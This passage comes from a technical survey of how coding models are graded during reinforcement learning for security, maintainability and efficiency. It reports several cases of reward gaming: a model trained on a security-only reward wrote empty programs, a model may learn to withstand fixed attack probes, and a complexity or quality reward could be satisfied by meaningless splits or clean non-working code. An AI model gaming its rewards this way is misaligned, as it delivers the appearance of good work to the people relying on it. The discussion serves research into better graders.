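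The definition of "real" matters too. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings in its true-positive rate. A "won't fix" finding is a genuine bug that the maintainer is unlikely to address, perhaps because ordinary use never reaches the affected code. This is a fair way to count discoveries, but a training grader that did the same would penalise code that maintainers consider acceptable.

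Results also vary widely with who uses the tools and how. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports that were confirmed ranged from about 5% of those the curl project received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, another open-source project.

None of these percentages measures how many flaws an agent misses. Lbath and colleagues measured the accuracy of reports because nobody knows how many undiscovered vulnerabilities real software contains. A training grader also has to judge programs in which it finds no flaws, and the evidence from real projects doesn't provide an error rate for those judgments.

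### Training on a static analyser's verdict

Yao and colleagues call their training method REAL. They presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and its reward is

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × function

Here quality is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, function is the share of unit tests that the program passes, and α sets the balance between them. A program that does not run gets −1. The functional term is needed because, in early experiments with a security reward alone, the coding model learned to write empty programs and comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

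They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One security benchmark, SecCodePLT+, has 164 test tasks covering many types of weakness. The other, SafeSQL, has 85 tasks where the code could easily be open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: passes tests | Analyser finds nothing | Both | SafeSQL: passes tests | Analyser finds nothing | Both |
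|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both (REAL) | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Functional success rose far above that of the untrained model and ended only one or two points below training on tests alone. The tests-only results show that security does not necessarily follow from correctness. On SafeSQL, the coding model learned to pass more tests, but nearly all of its programs became vulnerable, according to the analyser. Pasting the user's input straight into the query is probably the easiest way to return the right rows.

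The same analyser supplied the reward and did the evaluation. A score of 100% on SafeSQL therefore means that the analyser flagged nothing in 85 programs, which is what training had rewarded. At least some of the improvement is real. In one example from Yao and colleagues, the model switches from building queries out of text to using parameterised queries, the standard defence, which pass the user's input to the database as data so that it can't act as a command.

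Another model was trained with the benchmark's own safety tests as the security reward. The analyser classed 47.0% of its programs on SecCodePLT+ as secure, compared with 82.9% for REAL. The comparison favours REAL, because only REAL was trained against the analyser.

In *SecureCodeRL*, the security term had nothing to detect. The reward weighted functional correctness at 0.6 and Bandit's findings at 0.4. The functional term gave partial credit: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing something, and the rest in proportion to the tests passed. *SecureCodeRL* used DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B as the base model and 20 programming contest problems from APPS+ as the benchmark.

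Bandit was again both grader and evaluator. It found no flaws in any of the programs, before or after training, so the security term was the same for every evaluated program. Contest programs mostly read and print numbers, which leaves few chances to write the kind of flaw that Bandit detects. Functional success could not fall, because the fine-tuned baseline passed no tests. The best version after reinforcement learning passed at least one test on one problem out of 20. The rate of valid syntax rose from 45% to 60% in that version but fell to 15% and 25% in two others.

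### Training on a vulnerability reward model

Wu and colleagues don't use static analysers in reinforcement learning. They say that the analysers cover a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, that they can be slow, and that many need code that compiles, which a lone function often does not. Their method, SecCoderX, instead uses the reward model described above.

Training for security also needs tasks that are likely to make a coding model write insecure code. Wu and colleagues took vulnerable functions from existing datasets and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what kinds of project might contain them. Gemini then wrote programming requests, set in those projects, that were likely to lead to the same weakness. The result was 24,000 requests in five languages, each with a known weakness type for the reward model to check.

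These requests have no tests, so SecCoderX protects functionality by keeping the new program close to the one that the original model would have written:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The format score is 1 if the answer is in a code block. The security score is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The similarity score compares the structure of the two programs on a scale from 0 to 1.

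A secure program of about the same length with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. The same program with the vulnerability left in earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. An empty program is secure, but it earns 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3, so the model can no longer gain reward by writing one, as it did in Yao and colleagues' early experiments.

Wu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

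| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CWEval, secure programs | 33.6% | 38.7% |
| CWEval, functional tests passed | 60.2% | 56.1% |
| CyberSecEval, secure programs | 61.5% | 69.4% |
| CyberSecEval, functional score from a judge | 54.3% | 56.5% |
| HumanEval+, solved at first try | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues present SecCoderX as improving security without sacrificing functionality, and on most measures it did. But functional success fell by about four points on CWEval, the only one of the two security benchmarks that measures functionality with tests. Two older methods they tried on the same model lost between 11 and 19 points on the same measure.

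The benchmarks' own checkers, not the reward model, decided which programs were secure, so these gains of five to eight points are better evidence than REAL's much larger ones. These gains are also surprising, because the reward model barely outscores flagging everything. One explanation is that GRPO can learn from a small reward gap, only more slowly. When Wu and colleagues removed the security term, the share of secure programs fell by 6.0 points, which is nearly the whole gain.

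### Training on demonstrated attacks

FALCON, a grader built by Le and colleagues, tests code by running it. An attacker model writes probes, which are short scripts that call the new code with hostile input. The model leaves the expected outcome out of each probe, because a wrong guess would fail good code. Automatic checks discard any probe that replaces the function under attack or performs the dangerous operation itself. FALCON then runs the remaining probes in an isolated environment and records what the code does.

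Fixed rules search the record for memory crashes and other signs of a successful attack, such as the attacker's text reaching a system command. If the rules are inconclusive, a judge reads the record. But in reinforcement learning, FALCON uses only the fixed rules. A program loses its security reward only if they detect a violation, because false alarms would push the coding model towards over-defensive code.

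The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with GRPO on SecCodePLT+'s 655 training tasks. Half of the reward came from unit tests and half from a security grader. They compared FALCON with REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM, a reward model for code security, and also tried averaging the scores of pairs of graders. The table shows the share of programs that passed both the functional and the safety tests on new tasks.

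| Security grader | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM and REAL's analyser | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

No security grader had access to the safety tests, so the grader and the evaluator were separate. Yao and colleagues had reported that 60.4% of the 3-billion-parameter model's programs passed both the functional tests and the analyser. When safety tests replaced the analyser, 38.8% of the programs from a model of the same size passed both sets of tests. The two studies used different training algorithms, but a difference this large suggests that some of REAL's gain was specific to its analyser.

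The score combines function and security, so it cannot show whether functional success alone fell. In a separate experiment on SusVibes, Le and colleagues kept the models unchanged and had coding agents revise their own patches in response to counterexamples from FALCON. Each counterexample consisted of an attack and a record of the damage. Functional success rose for all four models, by 0.7 to 2.5 points.

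### What a clean verdict is worth

Code may get a clean score only because the grader has no pattern that matches the flaw. This is clearly true of static analysers, which rely on written rules. In *SecureCodeRL*'s preliminary tests, Bandit and a simple text search found no problems in 99.7% of StarCoder2-7B's programs, although only 20.2% of the programs were valid Python. Judges and reward models can also miss a flaw if they haven't learned a pattern that matches it.

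Le and colleagues tested how reliably a grader's approval indicated correct, secure code. They had GPT-5.4 mini write solutions to the CWEval tasks and revise them over five rounds using one of four kinds of feedback. They then compared how much each grader's verdicts improved with how much the share of programs passing hidden functional and security tests increased.

| Source of feedback | Rise in programs graded secure | Rise in programs passing the hidden tests |
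|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A judge reading the code | 16.0 points | None |
| Security tests written by a model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

By the end, the judge approved many more programs, but they did no better on the hidden tests. CodeQL's feedback did help, even though CodeQL had missed two thirds of the insecure cases in the other experiment. A grader that misses many faults can still be useful if acting on its warnings removes real ones. The objection is therefore stronger against calling a program secure because it has a clean score than against using the score in training, where a warning can steer the coding model away from at least one known mistake.

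FALCON's warnings rest on observed behaviour, but like other graders, it can pass insecure code if it doesn't try the right attack. To expose the fault in `read_file`, a probe would have to place a file in a neighbouring folder whose name also begins with `safedir`. If the probe used `/tmp` instead, the function would refuse access and keep its full reward. For reinforcement learning, Le and colleagues also wrote all the probes in advance, based on the untrained model's solutions, and they acknowledge that the coding model may learn to withstand those probes in particular. Large projects leave even more room for untested attacks. On SusVibes, FALCON's feedback raised GPT-5.4's security success from about 20% to 25%, averaged over three coding agents.

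A developer can check a grader for this problem before training by giving it pairs of programs that are identical except that one has the fault. A grader that accepts `read_file` both with and without the final slash does not detect that fault, however accurate it is on average.

### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof gives a clean verdict a definite meaning, because it shows that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof, so the grader does not have to trust the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years.

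The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to open-source software to try to make it crash. Each library has entry points, small programs that pass an input to the library's code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that an entry point exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Testing could not establish this because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

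The guarantee holds for 239 entry points and for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It does not cover code that those entry points never reach, larger inputs, differences between a real machine and the model, or any harm that lets the program exit normally. If Claude proved the same property for `read_file`, the function would still return the keys, because reading the wrong file is neither a crash nor a memory error.

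To rule out that leak, somebody would have to state the right property, for example that the function never opens a file outside `/safedir`, and define "outside" formally. If the definition counts a file as inside whenever its path starts with `/safedir`, the faulty function satisfies the property, and the checker will accept a proof that it is secure. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing the right model of the program. They work for a company that sells verification, but the path check supports their argument.

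Proofs about a design can also miss faults when the implementation departs from it. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, an account of verifying the company's own blockchain software, describes a fault that an ordinary review by Claude missed but a proof about the C++ code itself exposed.

Rewarding code only when it comes with a proof would nearly eliminate false acceptances for the property proved, but false rejections would be a problem. The prover may fail because the program is insecure, or because it is secure but hard to reason about. A coding model that received no reward in either case would learn to write code that is easy to prove. The proofs are also long. The total in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) averages almost 1.5 million lines per library, far more than a developer could produce for every attempt in a training run. Proofs are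 more practical for small pieces of code that recur in many tasks and have a property that is easy to state, such as a function that decides whether a path lies inside a folder.

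## Maintainability: grading the cost of future changes

A program is maintainable if other people can later change it quickly and with little risk of breaking something. Readability is narrower and covers only how quickly someone can follow the code as it stands. Style covers names, layout and comments, and compliance with conventions means doing things the way the rest of the project does. Readability, good style and compliance with conventions all tend to make later changes faster and safer, but code can have them and still be slow or risky to change.

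Suppose a shop charges for delivery by weight, and express delivery costs twice as much as standard. A coding model writes:

```python
def standard_fee(grams: int) -> int:
    """Return the standard delivery fee in cents."""
    return 400 if grams <= 2000 else 900

def express_fee(grams: int) -> int:
    """Return the express delivery fee in cents."""
    return 800 if grams <= 2000 else 1800
```

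On another attempt, it writes:

```python
F = {"standard": 1, "express": 2}

def fee(w, k):
    return (400 if w <= 2000 else 900) * F[k]
```

Both programs calculate the same fees. A style checker would score the first higher because it has descriptive names, type annotations and a short description of each function. But if the shop raises the weight limit from 2 to 3 kilograms, a programmer has to edit the first program in two places and the second in one. If the programmer misses the second place, a parcel of 2.5 kilograms will cost 400 cents by standard delivery and 1,800 by express, with no error message.

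The result reverses if the shop instead gives express parcels their own weight limit. The first program then needs one new number, while the second needs restructuring because one rule covers both services. So even someone who ignores style can't say which program is more maintainable without guessing what the shop will want next.

### Why maintainability is hard to ground

Reinforcement learning needs scores during the training run. A grader can run tests and attacks in that time, but nobody knows how much work a change will take until somebody makes it, perhaps a year later. The work also depends on who makes the change and on the rest of the project. For example, if a shop's other prices are all in a settings file, a program that stores its fees anywhere else puts them in the wrong place. A project's history rarely offers a fair comparison between two versions of the code, because programmers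 go on to change the version they accepted and never the one they rejected.

Researchers can compare how easily different code can be changed, but this takes many people. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others, who had not worked on the code before, then extended it without AI help. The code written with AI was not systematically easier or harder to extend. This is about as close as anyone gets to measuring maintainability directly, but it compares two ways of working on one application, and a training run would need a comparison like this for thousands of programs.

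Graders therefore score something else that they hope goes along with cheap changes.

### Complexity measures and linters

The stand-ins that take the least compute are calculated from the source code. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of decisions plus one. A linter is a static analyser that checks mainly for poor style and simple mistakes, such as unused variables or functions with too many arguments. Both are fast and consistent, but they can't show which of the two delivery programs would be easier to change. All three functions have a complexity of 2, and a linter would flag only the second program.

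Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, use a measure they call structural erosion, which is meant to detect a habit of coding agents: adding each new feature to a function that is already too complicated. They give every function a mass and calculate how much of the total lies in complex functions:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

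Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 2 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120, and the small ones have 2 × √9 = 6 each, or 60 together. Erosion is the large function's share of the total mass, 120/180, or 0.67. If an agent splits the large function in half, neither half exceeds the threshold and erosion drops to zero, whether or not the split makes sense. A coding model rewarded for low erosion could learn to make such splits everywhere.

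Still, erosion does differ between programs written by models and open-source projects. Orlanski and colleagues calculated it for programs by 15 coding models and for 473 open-source Python projects, and the average was 0.68 for the models and 0.34 for the projects. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, was 0.44 for the models and 0.19 for the projects. These comparisons don't establish whether code with lower scores is easier to change.

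### A judge with a general rubric

A judge can assess qualities that no formula covers, but which ones it assesses depends on the rubric. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) includes a typical rubric, which Llama-3.3-70B used to score code from 1 to 10. The rubric draws on Google's Python style guide, and six of its ten questions are about names, comments, type annotations or formatting. Only two, on whether functions have clear and separate responsibilities, are directly relevant to later changes, and none refers to the surrounding project. A judge using this rubric would probably give the first delivery program a higher score.

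Better questions would help, but a judge given only the new code has no way to detect that the project already has a function for the same job, or that the team plans to replace the module next month. Maintainers know such things, which may partly explain why human reviewers did relatively better on maintainability in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

### What maintainers would merge

A maintainer's decision to merge a change is a better guide, since maintainers have to work with the code afterwards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers would accept patches that pass tests. In results from March 2026, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for problems in SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The pull requests came from five models, ranging from the original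 Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know which patches came from people. They accepted 68% of the human ones, and METR treated that rate as an adjusted score of 100%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

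After this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Without it, the share is between a third and a half.

Only some of the refusals were about maintainability. The maintainers gave a main reason for each: the patch did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude 4 Opus got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more were refused for quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models of its time.

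METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The maintainers also worked without the projects' automated checks, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The models are all more than a year old, so the share of patches that maintainers would accept today may be quite different.

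If the human patches in the control group were all good enough, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them. A grader that copied their decisions perfectly would then have a reward gap (1 − a − b) of at most 0.68, even if it never accepted a bad patch. But much of the disagreement was over finishing touches. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge. A graded score might therefore be a steadier reward than a yes-or-no decision.

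### Rubrics written by maintainers

Maintainers can also write down their criteria so that a program and a judge can apply them to any number of attempts. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The coding model gets a short description and the project's guidelines for tests and style, and has to infer the rest from the repository.

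The graders run code where they can. They run the project's build and style checks and the maintainer's tests, with a language model adjusting function names and similar details so that a different but valid solution doesn't fail. They also run the coding model's own tests on the original code, where those tests should fail, because a test that passes before the fix doesn't detect the problem. Other checks limit which files a patch may touch and how much it may change. A judge reads the patch for qualities such as readability and idiomatic design, following a specific written instruction.

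Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails it, or a weighted extra. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the total weight it has earned.

One of the tasks shows how such a rubric can grade code on how well it will handle a later change. A C++ project wanted all its warnings to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest straight to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. The current output is the same as if every line had gone through the function. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker. No test of the current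 behaviour could detect the problem, and a linter would need a rule written for this project.

To check a rubric, its author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong solution, and Devin does the same. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, and if that fails, the rubric is too strict. This check directly addresses the overly specific criteria that Raghavendra and colleagues found in rubrics written by an agent. Finally, the author writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0% and 100%. A lead reviewer and a Cognition researcher also review the whole task.

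Lu and colleagues word their 81% claim in two ways. They say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and elsewhere that it makes 81% fewer errors than "other leading benchmarks", counting both wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected. If the first version is right, FrontierCode would accept about two wrong patches in the same circumstances where SWE-Bench Pro accepted ten. SWE-Bench Pro is a weak benchmark to compare against, given the many broken tasks that OpenAI's audit found. The claim also concerns whether solutions are right or wrong, so it is not evidence that the criteria for design and style predict how much work later changes will take.

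In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. The new version draws on 55% more repositories, has 43% more blocking criteria, and requires larger changes. The table gives some scores for the new version and the previous one.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
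|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These scores don't measure maintainability alone. A patch with a bug gets zero however well designed it is, and many of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether the patch fixes the same bug everywhere it occurs.

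Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it trains its own coding models, apparently including SWE-2. The rankings show no obvious favouritism, since SWE-2 was third of the eight models listed on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. But Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Epoch AI's independent listing, *FrontierCode 1.1*, takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard.

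Writing such rubrics to provide training rewards takes a lot of work. The original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of expert time, and a training run may need many thousands of tasks. But once a rubric exists, it can grade every attempt at its task with little extra effort.

### Attempting the next change

The remaining approach is to make a later change and see how difficult it is. *SlopCodeBench* does this with agents instead of people. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 steps, and at each step the agent has to extend its earlier program. The agent sees the new requirement and its own earlier code, but not the tests or its earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool for searching Python code. The next step adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built assumptions about Python into every function has to rewrite much of its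 program.

No agent completed a whole problem. The best, running on GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. This measure is strict because tests from earlier steps still count, so one early mistake can make all the later steps fail. Counting only the tests for the new requirement, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%. Across all models, the share of steps that passed the most basic tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a step more than doubled. Some of this decline would happen even with perfectly maintainable code, since the programs get bigger and the later requirements may be harder.

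Orlanski and colleagues also ran three of the models with a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, such as verbose code and needless complexity. Each cell below shows the figure for the ordinary prompt first, then the figure for this prompt.

| Model | Erosion | Steps passing every test | Steps passing the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | 26.0% → 23.5% |
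| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 23.5% → 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 28.1% → 24.0% |

The agents did no better at the later steps, although they should have if low erosion made code much easier to extend. GPT-5.5 went from 29 fully solved steps to 18. This is a reason to be wary of using a complexity measure as a reward, but it doesn't prove that the measure is useless. The prompt may have distracted the agents from getting the program right, which would hide any benefit of cleaner code. A fairer test would have the same agent extend two working programs that differ only in erosion.

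A training grader could run that kind of test. It would give a fixed agent each attempt and a follow-up request that the coding model had not seen, then score the attempt by whether the change worked and how much computation it took. The main obstacle is cost. Each step with GPT-5.5 cost about $1.51 on average, so trying three follow-up requests on each of eight attempts would cost around $36 per task. Somebody must also choose the requests, and as the delivery programs show, the choice can decide which attempt wins. An agent may also find different things difficult than a person would, although this matters less as agents take over more of the maintenance.

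### A code-quality library as the reward

Developers have mostly trained on the cheaper stand-ins. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined existing linters with checks of their own in a library that scores Python code. Like REAL, it takes its reward from program analysis. The library covers security, reliability and performance as well as maintainability, and it takes less than a second per program. Each problem it finds counts for between 0.5 (for information only) and 10 (critical). With W as the total,

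quality = 1 / (1 + W)

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

Correctness is the share of tests that the program passes. A single medium problem, which counts for 2.5, lowers quality from 1 to 0.29. A well-formatted program that passes every test but has one such problem earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. An equally well-formatted program that fails every test but has no quality problems earns 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70, so under these formulas the coding model can earn more by writing clean code that doesn't work.

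They trained three small models, with and without the quality term, on 200 programming problems generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the results on new problems.

| Model | Quality without → with the term | Correctness without → with the term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

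Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality rose without any loss of correctness. This is true of Qwen and Llama, but OLMo, the smallest and weakest of the three models, lost more than a quarter of its correctness.

To test whether the coding model had merely learned to score well with the library, human annotators compared pairs of programs from the two versions of Qwen without knowing which version had written which. They rated the program from the version trained with the quality term as higher quality in 78.6% of 159 pairs, so for this model the gain held up under human judgment.

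However, the annotators only compared snippets and did not have to change them. Readers notice type annotations and tidy conditions, which also satisfy a linter. Qwen's programs had also become more correct, which may have influenced some of the choices. In the four pairs that the paper prints, two of the programs written after quality training still contain unused code. One calculates a hash of its input and never uses it, and the other imports a mathematics module it doesn't need. Neither flaw would affect a user, but the library was supposed to discourage both.

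### Meta's Code Quality Score

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that comments on the quality of proposed code changes. The work uses AI feedback to train a reviewer rather than a coding model. One copy of Llama 3.1 70B, the detector, lists possible problems with a change, such as duplicated logic or poor readability. Another copy, the critic, scores each problem from 0 to 10, and the system drops those with low scores. Hand-written rules then remove more.

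The team first fine-tuned the detector on about 5,000 changes with useful comments by human reviewers. Developers then tried it on about 1,500 changes, giving each reported problem a thumbs up or down and explaining why. The team fine-tuned the critic on the better explanations, used it to score further output from the detector, and turned the scores into 8,400 preference pairs for a round of DPO. Wong and colleagues used the critic to create these pairs because they had found developers more willing to criticise one comment than to compare two whole reviews.

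For the evaluation, three other language models flagged possible problems in a separate set of changes, and the team made a list of the ones that two engineers agreed on. Precision is the share of the system's reported problems that match this list, and recall is the share of the list that the system reports.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama detector, untrained | 11.3% | 8.1% |
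| Detector after fine-tuning | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Detector after fine-tuning and DPO | 13.5% | 9.3% |
| Trained detector, critic and rules | 78.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as detector | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as detector and critic, with rules | 51.6% | 11.5% |

Training on the critic's scores improved the detector only slightly. Most of the precision came from discarding nearly everything the detector found. The figures imply a list of about 190 problems, so the complete system reported only about three problems per evaluation run, about two of which were on the list. An average over so few reports is not very reliable. The list also favours Claude, because Claude was one of the three models that proposed the problems, and it penalises any valid comment that none of the three proposed.

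On 200 reviews, half of which developers had liked, the critic agreed with the developers 62% of the time, a modest result since guessing would have given 50%. The untrained Llama agreed 56% of the time, or on 12 fewer reviews.

People rated the working system more favorably. Meta has made it available to more than 5,000 engineers, and about 60% of their thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks are positive, give or take ten points. Higher precision in the evaluation came with more positive clicks, though not in proportion. The clicks record whether a comment seemed helpful when the developer read it. Wong and colleagues leave the long-term effect on the codebase to later work, saying that measuring it would require continuous data collection.

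The system is deliberately tuned for high precision, because developers tolerate missed problems more readily than wrong comments. The same setting would make it almost useless as a reward for a coding model. With a recall of 1.2%, it would flag no problems in nearly every program, leaving GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. To train with it, a developer would have to loosen its filters and accept more false alarms.

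## Efficiency: measuring speed and memory or predicting them

A program is efficient if it uses little time and memory on realistic inputs. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order. The coding model writes:

```python
def unique(items):
    kept = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in kept:
            kept.append(x)
    return kept
```

On another attempt, it writes:

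```python
def unique(items):
    seen, kept = set(), []
    for x in items:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            kept.append(x)
    return kept
```

The first version compares each item with everything it has kept so far. For a list of 100,000 different items, that takes 100,000 × 99,999 / 2 comparisons, or about five billion. The second version uses a hash set, which calculates where an item would be and looks only there, so it needs about 100,000 lookups. With ten items, the first version makes 45 comparisons and the second makes ten lookups. Both finish almost instantly, so a test of that size shows no difference in speed.

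The growth rate of a program is how its work increases with the size of the input. If the list doubles, the first version does four times as much work and the second does twice as much, on any computer. Speed is how long a program takes on particular hardware. A processor that is twice as fast roughly halves both times but leaves the growth rates unchanged. Two programs can have the same growth rate but very different speeds, for example because one makes a needless copy of the data at every step.

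Which version is better also depends on the input. If the 100,000 items include only ten different values, the first version makes at most a million comparisons and is fast enough for most purposes. The second version needs extra memory for the set, and it fails if the items are lists, because Python can't put a list in a set. A grader therefore has to check that a program is correct on the intended inputs before grading its speed.

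### Why timings are noisy, and what helps

The natural way to grade speed is to measure it. A grader can time both functions on 100,000 different items, without needing a judge's opinion on which is faster. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) adds that growth rates miss much of what determines real speed, including the choice of library, the compiler and the processor's memory. A reward based only on growth rate would also give many programs the same score, and reinforcement learning can't learn from equal scores.

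The same program rarely takes the same time twice. Other jobs on the machine slow it down, and a second run may be faster because the data is already in a cache, a small store of fast memory. Compiler settings also affect measurements. An optimising compiler removes some kinds of waste itself, so an improvement measured with optimisation turned off may disappear in the version that users run.

Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, timed 500 pairs of identical programs with a tool designed for precise benchmarking. One program in the pair appeared to be 1.12 times as fast as the other on average, and 1.91 times as fast in the top 5% of pairs. Timing can be even less reliable during a training run. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, ranked programs by speed against human solutions to the same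 contest problem. When they timed programs on the machines also running the training, an unchanged program's rank moved by an average of 41.2 percentile points between runs.

GRPO magnifies noise like this when it divides by the standard deviation, which is partly why Chambon and colleagues left out the division.

Several methods make timings steadier. Chambon and colleagues moved the timing to separate machines that isolate each program, and corrected for changes in the machines' overall speed. The correction raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means the order is identical. *EffiBench-X* (2025), a benchmark of efficiency in several languages, also runs each program in an isolated container, with fixed time and memory limits. A grader can repeat each measurement and take the median, although this multiplies the computing time.

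Larger inputs help because they make real differences in running time bigger than the measurement noise. The tests that came with Chambon and colleagues' contest problems took an average of 0.088 seconds, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change the ranking. The researchers had a language model write programs that generate large inputs, and kept only tests on which the human solutions produced the same output. The share of problems whose tests separated fast solutions from slow ones clearly enough for training rose from at most 3.8% with the original tests to 48.2% with the new ones.

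Shypula and colleagues ran C++ programs on gem5, a detailed processor simulator, set up to imitate an Intel Skylake chip. A deterministic program takes the same simulated time on every run, so any measured difference comes from the code. But simulation is slow, and the researchers ran more than 42 million simulations. They dropped tests that took longer than two minutes to simulate, which may have excluded the large inputs that reveal when a program's running time grows too quickly. The results are also specific to the simulated chip, and a program tuned for one processor may lose its advantage on another. *Beyond the Need for Speed* (Rajput and Sharma, 2026) uses a deterministic simulator in the same way to reward code that saves energy.

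A grader can also count the instructions a processor executes, which is steadier than timing them. But Chambon and colleagues note that the count is not the same as elapsed time. A program that executes few instructions may still spend most of its time waiting for data from memory.

### Training on measured speed

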